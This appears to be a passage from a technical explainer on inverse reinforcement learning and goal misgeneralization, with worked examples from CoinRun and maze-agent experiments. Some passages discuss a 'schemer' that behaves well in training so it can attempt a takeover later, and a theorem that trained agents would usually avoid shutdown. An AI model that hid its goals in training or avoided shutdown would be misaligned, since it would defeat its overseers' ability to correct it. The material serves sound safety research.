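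| Runs of an agent with such an optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in the states the agent visits |

The last row allows the most freedom in the rewards. An optimal agent may never enter large parts of its environment that it could reach. The rewards there can vary widely and still fit the agent's runs, as long as they don't make it worthwhile for the agent to leave its usual path.

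People can also judge behavior instead of demonstrating it, often by picking the better of two runs. Their judgments are more informative if they make mistakes more often when the runs are close in value, as in the Boltzmann model, because the error rate then shows how far apart the values are. A judge who never errs reveals only the order, which may not be enough to determine the best action when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that a safe action pays 1 and a risky one pays 3 or 0 with equal probability. Changing the 3 to 1.5 leaves the order of the results the same, but the risky action's average falls from 1.5 to 0.75, so the safe action becomes the better choice.

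### When the ambiguity is harmless

Ambiguity is a problem only if the candidate rewards differ in a way that matters for the task. Suppose engineers infer a reward from a skilled warehouse worker and train a robot on it in the same warehouse. They need only a reward with the same optimal policies as the worker's. Skalse and colleagues show that optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrations are enough to find one if the environment stays fixed. Boltzmann-type comparisons are also enough, but error-free comparisons of parts of runs sometimes aren't.

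This guarantee covers a robot that finds an optimal policy. Practical training methods may not find one, and then the ranking of worse policies also matters. With a reward of $-100$ for the gem, an imperfect learner would go out of its way to avoid it, though the worker quite liked it. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies.

Skalse and Abate distinguish imitating an agent from learning its preferences. A false account of those preferences is acceptable for imitation if it helps, but when the aim is to learn the preferences themselves, two different rewards are different answers even if they produce the same behavior.

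### When the environment changes

Two rewards that produce the same behavior in one environment can produce different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose an agent chooses once between actions $a$ and $b$, and the episode then ends. Action $a$ leads to state $s_1$ or state $s_2$ with probability one half each, and action $b$ gives a reward of 0. Reward A is 1 in both states, while reward B is 11 in $s_1$ and $-9$ in $s_2$. The average reward for $a$ is 1 in both cases, so an optimal agent chooses $a$ under either reward, and a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses $a$ with the same probability under both.

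Now suppose that an intervention on the mechanism behind action $a$ makes $s_1$ only 10% likely. Reward A still averages 1, so an agent with this reward still chooses $a$. The average for reward B becomes

$$0.1\times11+0.9\times(-9)=-7,$$

so an agent with reward B switches to $b$. An observer who had watched either agent forever before the change could not have predicted which choice it would make.

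The gap between the two rewards can be as large as one likes. To find a reward that averages 1 before the change and any chosen number $L$ after it, we solve for the payments $x$ in $s_1$ and $y$ in $s_2$:

$$0.5x+0.5y=1,\qquad 0.1x+0.9y=L.$$

Setting $L=-7$ gives reward B, while $L=100$ gives payments of $-122.75$ and $124.75$. Two different probability distributions always produce two independent equations, so there is always a solution. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Take any reward $R_1$, any old dynamics $\tau_1$, any new dynamics $\tau_2$ and any target $L(s,a)$. Some reward $R_2$ is equivalent to $R_1$ under S'-redistribution in the old environment, and has

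$$\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau_2(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big]=L(s,a)\quad\text{wherever }\tau_1(s,a)\ne\tau_2(s,a).$$

The result also applies to anything an observer could calculate from the Q-function, including the policies and runs in the table. It covers the common case in which engineers infer a reward in a simulator whose physics differs slightly from the real world's.

The proof places no limit on the size of the rewards, and it needs extreme rewards when the change in the environment is small. If the probability of $s_1$ falls from 50% to 49%, a reward that averages 1 before the change and $-7$ after it must be 401 in $s_1$ and $-399$ in $s_2$. An observer who knew that every reward was between $-20$ and 20 could be sure that the new average lay between 0.62 and 1.38, and that the agent would still choose $a$. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for unrestricted rewards, but a known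 limit on rewards can restore one for small enough changes.

The theorem also requires that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. If it could depend only on the present state and the action, the reward for choosing $a$ would be 1 whatever happened next, and reward B would not be a candidate. S'-redistribution would then disappear, and the Q-function would determine the reward uniquely. But ruling out rewards that depend on the next state is an assumption about the agent, and Skalse and colleagues warn that it may not be warranted. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket cares which result follows.

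This shows only what is possible, not that an IRL method would choose reward B. Ng and Russell's preference for small rewards would favor reward A, whose values are much smaller. That inductive bias gives the right answer only if the agent actually has reward A. Lazzati and Metelli's *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* addresses the same problem: rewards that explain an expert's behavior equally well may call for different policies in a new environment.

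### When the observer does not know how rational the agent is

All these results assume that the observer has the right behavioral model. People are neither optimal nor Boltzmann-rational, and their mistakes follow patterns. One well-studied pattern is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+kt)$ instead of $\gamma^t$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit at the step after that is worth 30. With $k=1$, the plan looks worthwhile at the start:

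$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1.$$

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so going home is better. Someone who does not foresee this change of mind will buy the membership and never use it. An observer who assumes consistent planning might conclude that she likes owning a membership card and doesn't care about fitness. Skalse and Abate prove that, for agents who discount non-exponentially, IRL generally cannot recover enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

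An observer might try to infer the person's rationality and her reward together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair $(p,R)$, where the planner $p$ is a rule that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. The planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives forms a compatible pair with every $R$. So without assumptions about the planner, the observer can learn nothing about the reward from behavior.

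Observing more environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast their problem with two kinds of ambiguity that Amin and Singh described in 2016. In the first, rewards differ only by a constant or a change of scale, which is harmless. In the second, different rewards produce the same behavior in one environment, but observers can tell them apart by watching optimal behavior under all possible dynamics. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the planner is also unknown, and it can remain so even after those observations because it could account for whatever the person did in each new environment.

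The natural response is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They then construct several pairs that fit the policy and are very simple once the policy is known. For the gym member, they would look like this:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about her |
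|---|---|---|
| Gives too little weight to later rewards | Values fitness | She wants to be fit but lacks resolve |
| Outputs the observed policy for every reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, otherwise 0 | She wanted to do exactly what she did |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-1$ for whatever the policy does, otherwise 0 | She always does what she least wants to do |
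| Pursues the opposite of any reward, with too little weight on later rewards | Values being unfit | She wants to be unfit and works against her own aim |

The top row is the account most people would give. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three rows degenerate pairs. Any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. So in any reasonable programming language, the degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. In a talk on the result, Armstrong described the simplest explanations of human behavior as things like "humans are fully rational."

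The bottom row follows from a different construction, which reverses both the sign of the reward and the planner's response to it. This leaves the policy unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer a reward over its opposite. An assistant that optimized the opposite reward would do the person great harm.

### Objections to the simplicity argument

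In a published review of the version submitted to NIPS 2018, one referee pointed out that the proofs treat programs as equally simple when their lengths differ by no more than some constant, and that this constant could be large. This matters because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of length, so an intended pair 20 bits shorter than a degenerate one would be about a million times as probable. The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but not that a degenerate pair is the shortest.

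Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that Occam's razor would favor the wrong answer also requires the reasonable pair to be much more complicated than the simplest one, which they label a conjecture. Their main reason for it is that a reasonable pair must specify how biased the person is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, thinking of an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences. They add that judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that centuries of work have not produced a simple method for separating desires from biases. The same referee thought the corresponding assumption in the submitted version lacked support, but found their reply convincing.

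The conjecture is still open to doubt. A reasonable pair may be very complicated, but so is human behavior, and the argument depends on which of the two takes the longer program. If people's behavior comes from desires and biases, the shortest program that produces it might simulate them, and would then already contain most of the information in the reasonable pair. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely, but their qualitative arguments do not rule it out. Even if the shortest program did work this way, the reversed pair would still be about as simple as the reasonable one.

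An observer could also exclude the degenerate pairs by assuming that people do not work against their own aims. This modest assumption rules out only the most obvious cases. It still allows, for example, that the gym member follows a fixed routine on weekdays and acts on her desires at weekends, and small variations on this can produce many more wrong pairs. Each new exclusion is also another assumption about rationality that the observer has not learned from behavior.

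Another referee objected that the paper includes no experiments with people, and that existing IRL methods work well enough in practice even though they don't guarantee finding the true reward. The second objection is a fair defense of IRL as a way to copy skilled behavior, but it is weaker when someone wants to know what the gym member would choose if she had more resolve, because the pairs in the table imply different choices.

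People make such judgments about each other every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would let an observer infer the rest. Most people who hear about the unused gym membership assume she wanted to get fit, because they already believe that people who join gyms usually want to.

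## Why does the same ambiguity apply to the goal an agent learns in training?

An observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning has to infer the reward from behavior. The designers of the CoinRun agent wrote the reward themselves, but they do not know which goal the network formed while it learned to earn that reward. Results about inferring rewards do not settle this question by themselves.

The two problems are linked because the reward affects the network only through the agent's behavior in training. The training algorithm increases the probability of moves that led to high rewards, but the network never receives the rule that produced those rewards.

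Suppose two teams train agents on levels where the coin is always at the far end. One team wants its agent to collect coins, so it gives 10 points for touching the coin. The other wants its agent to reach the end of the level, so it gives 10 points for getting there. If both teams start from the same network and use the same random numbers, every step earns the same reward and leads to the same adjustment in both projects, so the teams finish with identical networks. In a level where the coin lies far from the quickest route to the end, the same network cannot do what both teams want. At least one team has therefore trained an agent that does the wrong thing even though its reward was correct, but we cannot tell which team from this argument.

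Neither team rewarded the wrong thing, a mistake the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. The report's example is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly.

### The goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the set of goals that fit an agent's training. They divide the states of the environment into those that the agent visited in training, $S_{\text{train}}$, and those that it did not, $S_{\text{ood}}$ (for "out of distribution"). A goal is a list $\theta$ with one reward for each state. The training-compatible goal set contains every $\theta$ under which the trained agent's action is the best one in every visited state:

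$$G_T=\Big\{\theta:\ \pi(s)\in\arg\max_a Q_\theta(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s\in S_{\text{train}}\Big\},$$

where $\pi$ is the trained agent's policy and $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the best return it can expect under $\theta$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An IRL observer who watched the finished agent in its training levels, and assumed that it was optimal, would arrive at the same set. For CoinRun, it includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

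The definition allows many different rewards in $S_{\text{ood}}$. Krakovna and Kramar point out that rearranging the rewards of unvisited states does not change any reward the agent received, and conclude that the rearranged goal is still in the set. Their conclusion holds for states the agent could not have reached in training, such as CoinRun levels with the coin elsewhere. As in IRL, it can fail for states the agent could have reached but did not visit, because a large enough reward there would make a detour worthwhile.

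The definition also assumes that the agent learned its training task perfectly. A real CoinRun agent sometimes jumps into an enemy, which is a bad move whether its goal is the coin or the end of the level, so neither goal would strictly belong to its set. A more realistic definition would allow small shortfalls in performance and so include more goals.

### When a training environment is ambiguous

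Friedl and colleagues state the problem in terms of shifts, which makes it easier to connect to robust training. They treat an agent as a map that gives a policy for every shift $\sigma$ in its environment, and call it robustly capable on a set of shifts if its policy is optimal under each of them. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of shifts that the developers train on, $U$ the utility function that they train with, and $\Pi^*_U(\sigma)$ the set of policies that are optimal for $U$ under $\sigma$. The training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and another utility function $\tilde U$ if

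$$\Pi^*_U(\sigma)=\Pi^*_{\tilde U}(\sigma)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal{S}.$$

If $U$ rewards touching the coin and $\tilde U$ rewards reaching the end of the level, then CoinRun levels with new wall layouts meet this condition when the coin is always at the end.

The ambiguity would be harmless if the two goals also led to the same behavior everywhere else. Friedl and colleagues therefore add that $\tilde U$ substantially diverges from $U$ if, under at least one possible shift, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ is very suboptimal for $U$, though they set no threshold for "very". Moving the coin to a ledge far from the quickest route is such a shift, because an agent taking that route to the end will always miss the coin. If the coin lay on the route, the agent would collect it in passing and the two goals would not diverge.

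In their terms, an agent's goal misgeneralizes if the agent is robustly capable for $U$ in training, but on some new shifts is robustly capable for $\tilde U$ instead, and this serves $U$ very badly. Suppose a training method may output any agent that is robustly capable on $\mathcal{S}$. By their Lemma 1, if the training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, the method may output an agent whose goal misgeneralizes.

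The proof constructs such an agent. In CoinRun, one such agent follows the quickest safe route to the end of the level under every shift, so it is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere. By ambiguity, its policies are also optimal for $U$ under every training shift, so the method may output this agent. When the developers move the coin to the ledge, the agent still runs to the end, and by substantial divergence it does very badly on $U$.

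This argument would work even without full ambiguity, as long as the two goals shared at least one optimal policy under each training shift. In the earlier example, the mouse has two equally short routes to the corner, and only one passes the cheese. The goals "reach the corner" and "get the cheese" have different sets of optimal policies, so the maze is not ambiguous by the definition. But a mouse that wanted to reach the corner and always happened to take the route with the cheese would still score perfectly in training.

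### Three premises and a "may"

The reasoning behind the lemma can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. Training selects an agent only by its performance on the chosen set of shifts.
2. Some other goal has the same optimal policies as the intended goal throughout that set, and calls for very different behavior outside it.
3. Nothing else in training favors the intended goal.

If all three are true, training may produce an agent with the other goal.

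The premise that training selects agents by their performance describes ordinary reinforcement learning well, but developers do not have to train that way. Friedl and colleagues limit their claim to feedback that depends only on the agent's behavior, and hope that future work will provide other feedback through interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings. Training until the agent passes stricter tests on the same shifts would not settle which goal it learned, because an agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the end of the level would both pass.

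It is easy to find another goal that fits the same training levels, such as changing "touch the coin" to "touch the coin if it is at the end of the level, and otherwise stay away from it". An agent with either goal would behave the same way in every training level. Any intended goal can be changed like this if training leaves out some situations and the new goal can depend on whatever distinguishes them. To rule out these alternatives, designers would have to include situations that penalize every one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how training for low worst-case regret can make use of such situations.

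Goals that fit the same training can also differ in how much harm they would do later. In the discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, one contributor contrasts a "fitness-seeker", which aims at whatever training selects for, with a "schemer", which behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other aim later. The contributor thinks a fitness-seeker would probably behave in deployment much as it did in training, but that schemers are the most likely to attempt a takeover. If this is right, developers could not tell how worried to be just from a proof that some unintended goal fits the training.

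The least secure premise is that nothing else favors the intended goal, because a training method's inductive bias might. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining a method as indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either. The lemma therefore applies whether a method would produce a coin-seeking agent in 999 of every 1,000 attempts or in only one, as long as the developers don't know this. In both cases they may get the wrong agent, but the lemma doesn't establish how likely that is. In the CoinRun experiments, the inductive bias evidently favored the end of the level over the coin.

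### An agent might have no single goal

All of this assumes that a trained agent has a goal. A network could instead contain many tendencies that become active in different circumstances. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner might be drawn to the corner from far away and to the cheese when it is close, with neither tendency consistently overriding the other. No simple reward function would describe its behavior, and the question of which goal it "really" learned might have no useful answer.

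One reply is that a behavioral objective does not have to appear anywhere in the network. Someone could write a reward that makes each of the mouse's moves optimal by letting the values of the corner and the cheese depend on the mouse's position and the layout of the maze. But a reward fitted to the mouse's past moves may be useless for predicting what it will do in a new maze, and we talk about goals in order to make such predictions.

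The ambiguity does not depend on the agent having a goal. Many policies agree on every training level and differ elsewhere, whether they come from one goal, several tendencies or a table of memorized moves. The objection casts doubt on whether the agent would fail competently. An agent with conflicting tendencies might waver between the corner and the cheese. That would be a problem, but not goal misgeneralization, because the agent would not be pursuing any other goal well. For goal misgeneralization, Friedl and colleagues require the agent to be optimal for $\tilde U$ in the new situations, and their lemma shows only that such an agent could fit the training.

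An agent's aims might also change after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes a model that predicts an AI's motivations from the behavior that training selects, and acknowledges that it leaves out the effects of the AI's own reflection and deliberation. If an AI can reason about what it wants, even knowing its goal completely at the end of training might not be enough to predict what it will do later.

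### If training drew a compatible goal at random

Krakovna and Kramar try to establish what an agent would probably do, not just what it may do, by assuming that training draws a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They then consider a new situation in which one action shuts the agent down, and conclude that it would probably avoid shutdown.

Suppose the agent can shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there indefinitely. Shutting down gives its reward once, while staying in a room gives that room's reward at every step. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, staying forever is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ times the room's reward. Take a compatible goal that assigns a reward of 40 to shutdown and 3, 2 and 1 to the rooms. The best room is worth 30, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the shutdown reward with any room's reward, that room becomes worth 400, and the agent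 enters it instead of shutting down.

Each of the three swaps produces a different goal. All of them are still compatible with training, because only the rewards of unvisited states have changed. So for every compatible goal that favors shutdown, there are three that oppose it. Of the 24 ways to distribute the four rewards, 6 lead to shutdown and 18 do not. If the rewards were closer together, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, even fewer would lead to shutdown, because the best room would always be worth more. In general, let $n$ be the number of states that the agent can reach from the new situation and revisit often enough for their expected discounted visits to exceed 1. The theorem states that at least a fraction

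$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With 99 such states, this is 99%. The number of states that qualify rises as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because later visits then count for more.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training draws this goal at random from the compatible set.
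- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get back from the new situation to any state that it visited in training.

The theorem depends on the assumption that continued activity can only add to the return. If the four rewards were $-40$, $-3$, $-2$ and $-1$, the best available room would give the agent a return of at most $-10$, and the agent would shut down in 18 of the 24 cases, because stopping early avoids further negative rewards.

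The random draw is harder to defend. It turns the theorem's count of goals into a probability, but a weaker assumption would be enough, namely that training gives equal chances to goals that differ only by a swap of rewards among unvisited states. Real training methods are unlikely to satisfy even this assumption, because networks carry over what they have learned to similar situations. The CoinRun agents are evidence against such a draw. Most compatible goals assign unrelated rewards to the states of a level with a moved coin, so an agent with a randomly drawn goal would usually head for some arbitrary place. The trained agents generally ran to the end of the level instead.

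The result still shows that, under these assumptions, an agent would usually avoid shutdown if training did nothing to shape its preferences about new situations, even though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Whether a real agent would avoid shutdown depends on the inductive bias that the random draw leaves out.

### What an observer can still predict

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can predict about an agent's behaviour in a new environment without knowing its internal workings. They first assume the observer knows the agent's utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent maximizes its expected value according to its own causal model of the world. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment. Several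 models can meet this condition and still make different predictions about other environments.

In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. The utility is 1 if a health marker is good after treatment and 0 otherwise. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Treatment A works for all of these patients and B works for half of them. Developers then want to use the system on patients who all take a second drug that puts their blood pressure in this range. Which treatment will the system prefer for them?

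The drug changes nothing for the 40% who would have been in the range anyway, so they contribute $0.4-0.2=0.2$ to A's advantage over B. The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The system might believe that A would work for all of them and B for none, or the reverse, so its estimate of A's advantage could be anywhere from $0.2-0.6=-0.4$ to $0.2+0.6=0.8$. Because this range includes positive and negative values, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the same training data. In one, A succeeds 80% of the time under the new drug and B 20%, while in the other A succeeds 40% of the time and B 80%.

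With $P_A$ and $P_B$ for probabilities under each treatment, $Y$ for the health marker and $Z=1$ for blood pressure in the range, the lower limit is

$$P_A(Y=1,Z=1)-P_B(Y=1,Z=1)-\big(1-P(Z=1)\big).$$

If this is above 0, the system must prefer A. With the same success rates within the range, it is above 0 when more than two thirds of the training patients are in the range. The system's choice is therefore much easier to predict under an intervention that produces conditions common in training than under one that produces rare conditions. Data from several environments tighten the limits. But if the system learns only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule anything out, whatever the training data.

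So far the observer has known the goal. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the system has instead learned a proxy, $Y^*$, such as its own idea of a patient's health. Without an assumption about how $Y^*$ relates to $Y$, the observer cannot predict the system's decisions in the new environment. They show that an assumption about training can restore a limit on A's advantage. Suppose that whenever the marker is good, the proxy also counts the patient as healthy with probability at least $\alpha$, whatever the treatment and blood pressure. With $\alpha=0.9$, A's advantage is at least $0.9\times0.4-1=-0.64$.

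| What the observer assumes about the system | Possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|
| It values the health marker and is grounded | $-0.40$ to $0.80$ |
| It values the marker, and its beliefs about training may be off by up to 0.1 | $-0.55$ to $0.88$ |
| It values a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of good marker readings | $-0.64$ to $0.82$ |
| It values an unknown proxy | $-1$ to $1$ |

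Even perfect agreement on good readings ($\alpha=1$) gives a lower limit of only $-0.6$, because the assumption does not restrict how the proxy treats patients whose marker is bad. Friedl and colleagues describe these results as covering only proxies that stay correlated with the real utility under shifts. In the example, however, Bellot and colleagues assume the correlation only in the training environment, and the range is wide enough to cover any change in it elsewhere.

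The same calculation gives little reassurance about CoinRun. If we treat a whole run as one decision, and let $Z=1$ mean that the coin is in mid-level, the lower limit approaches $-1$ as the share of training runs with the coin there falls toward zero. This holds even if the observer knows that the agent wants coins. The agent might believe, for instance, that coins in mid-level are worthless, and nothing in its training would have corrected that belief.

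## Which of the goals that fit does training actually produce?

Even when many goals are compatible with an agent's training, the training method might produce the same two or three every time and never produce the rest. To find out which goals it produces, researchers train agents on an ambiguous task and then test them in situations where the compatible goals lead to different behavior.

### The first demonstrations

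Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in deep reinforcement learning. They repeated training with several random seeds, which set chance elements such as a network's starting weights, and saw the same unintended behavior across seeds.

Running to the end of a CoinRun level fits at least two proxy goals, moving right and reaching the wall at the end. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going every time, which suggests that its goal was to move right. Their training algorithm, PPO, also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, and adding a coin to the screen made no discernible difference. The same training process therefore produced a policy that moved right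 and a critic that assigned high value to being near the wall.

The failure was easy to reduce in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin in the test levels, and randomizing its position in more of the training levels helped further.

Agents in a maze game needed more varied training than agents in the coin game before they stopped relying on location. An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and these agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. This may be because the corner remains a good guess when the cheese is always nearby, whereas an agent that runs to the end of a level will often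 miss a coin that could be anywhere in it.

In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar color and the familiar shape. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time.

An agent can learn a proxy that matches the intended goal only imperfectly in training. In another game, agents used keys to open chests and earned a reward only for the chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so finding keys was the main difficulty. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed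 what it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn such a proxy because it comes up more often than the rewarded event. They also expect agents to favor proxies that depend on features the network learns easily.

Shah and colleagues found a milder failure in a grid game where agents gain a point for each apple and lose a point when they collide with a monster. Agents can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth collecting. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

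The 25-step agent still collected some apples after the monsters were gone. Its behavior fell between the intended goal and a goal of always preferring shields, so an agent need not learn either of the goals its designers are comparing.

Shah and colleagues expect that inductive biases usually make one compatible goal much more likely than the others. They acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

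### What maze agents prefer outside their training

Brown and Young trained many agents in slightly different ways and measured what each one preferred, rather than building a test around one expected failure. The agents move through small, randomly generated mazes toward an object with a fixed color and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gains 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it.

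Three colors and four shapes give 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal. They then copied each agent eight times and gave each copy a second stage of training on a different one of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue goals in the second stage because red and blue each fill one color channel of the image, so the results would have been symmetrical. This made 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

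These agents saw only one object at a time in training. For the tests with pairs, Brown and Young added a new color and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

The agents could have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed Boltzmann-rational choices, so that the agent prefers object A to object B with probability

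$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time. No set of scores could describe an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near ties left out, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. That is an average over a larger group of almost 300 agents, many of which trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

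The agents therefore had fairly consistent behavioral objectives in situations where their training had not determined what they should do. This partly addresses the worry that an ambiguous task would leave an agent with conflicting tendencies and no stable aim, but it doesn't show that anything like a score exists inside the network.

Shape generally mattered more than color. Brown and Young connect this to earlier findings that convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, tend to classify objects by shape. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, and their agent chose color over shape. The particular features seem to matter too. Brown and Young's agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the color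 of the maze walls, had the weakest influence of any training feature.

Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. One agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. When both stages shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more after the second stage than before it, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

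### Predicting preferences from an agent's training

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the sequence of training goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, describes each agent with ten numbers, one for each color and shape, although the real network has 4.8 million parameters. Let $w$ be the list of these numbers, and let $\phi$ be a list with a 1 for each feature that an object has and a 0 for every other feature. The object's value to the agent is

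$$v=\phi\cdot Sw,$$

and the agent reaches the object, when it is the only one present, with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$. The table $S$, called the saliency matrix, sets how quickly training changes the value of each feature. It also lets training on one feature affect another. In the fitted model, for example, training on diamonds makes circles more attractive.

Simulated training adjusts $w$ so that the agent reaches its goal more often. It also includes a bonus for randomness, weighted by a number $\tau$, which stops the adjustment once the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If training on a goal $\phi$ continues to that point, and the maze contains no other object, the new list is

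$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi.$$

The fraction divides the gap between the goal's value and its target by how strongly the goal's features respond to training. The formula is a projection. It moves $w$ the shortest distance that gives the goal its target value, so many of the agent's other preferences stay the same.

Take a small example with three features, in the order red, diamond and cross. Suppose that $S$ has 1, 1 and 2 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, that $1/\tau=2$, and that $w$ starts at $(0,0,0)$. The first stage trains the agent on red diamonds. Here $S^{\top}\phi=(1,1,0)$, which has a squared length of 2, so

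$$w=(0,0,0)+\frac{2-0}{2}(1,1,0)=(1,1,0).$$

The second stage trains it on red crosses. Now $S^{\top}\phi=(1,0,2)$, which has a squared length of 5. A red cross already has a value of 1 because the agent values red, so

$$w=(1,1,0)+\frac{2-1}{5}(1,0,2)=(1.2,\,1,\,0.4).$$

Multiplying by $S$ gives values of 1.2 for red, 1 for diamonds and 0.8 for crosses. The same calculation for other training sequences gives the following results:

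| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

When these agents are offered a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross, the one trained only on red crosses strongly prefers the cross. The one that first trained on red diamonds slightly prefers the diamond, even though its most recent training rewarded it for reaching crosses. It had less to learn about crosses because its existing preference for red already helped it reach them.

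The full model has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents: 55 entries of $S$, the value of $\tau$, and a common starting value for $w$. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs that were not near ties. A version that considered only the last training stage was correct in 77.28%. But in many tests the agent reached neither object, and when Brown and Young removed that outcome from the comparison, the full model's accuracy fell to 79.03%.

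A harder test was to fit the model to single-stage agents and use it to predict the preferences of two-stage agents. Its average error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for a uniform guess. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages was almost as accurate overall, at 87.10%, even though Brown and Young found clear effects of order when two goals shared a feature.

Brown and Young studied one network design, one training algorithm and one type of maze, with at most two stages of training. They trained only one agent, with one random seed, on each training sequence, and they suggest that using many similar sequences serves a similar purpose to repeating seeds. But one agent per sequence cannot show how often two agents with the same training would develop different preferences. Designers would need to know this before relying on inductive bias to produce the goal they want.

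Designers would also need to know whether the bias agrees with their intentions. A strong preference for crosses is helpful if the red-cross agent's designers wanted it to find crosses, but harmful if they wanted it to find red objects. Brown and Young could measure the bias because they had hundreds of cheap agents to test, whereas a developer with one large, expensive system has much less evidence.

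### Evidence from language models

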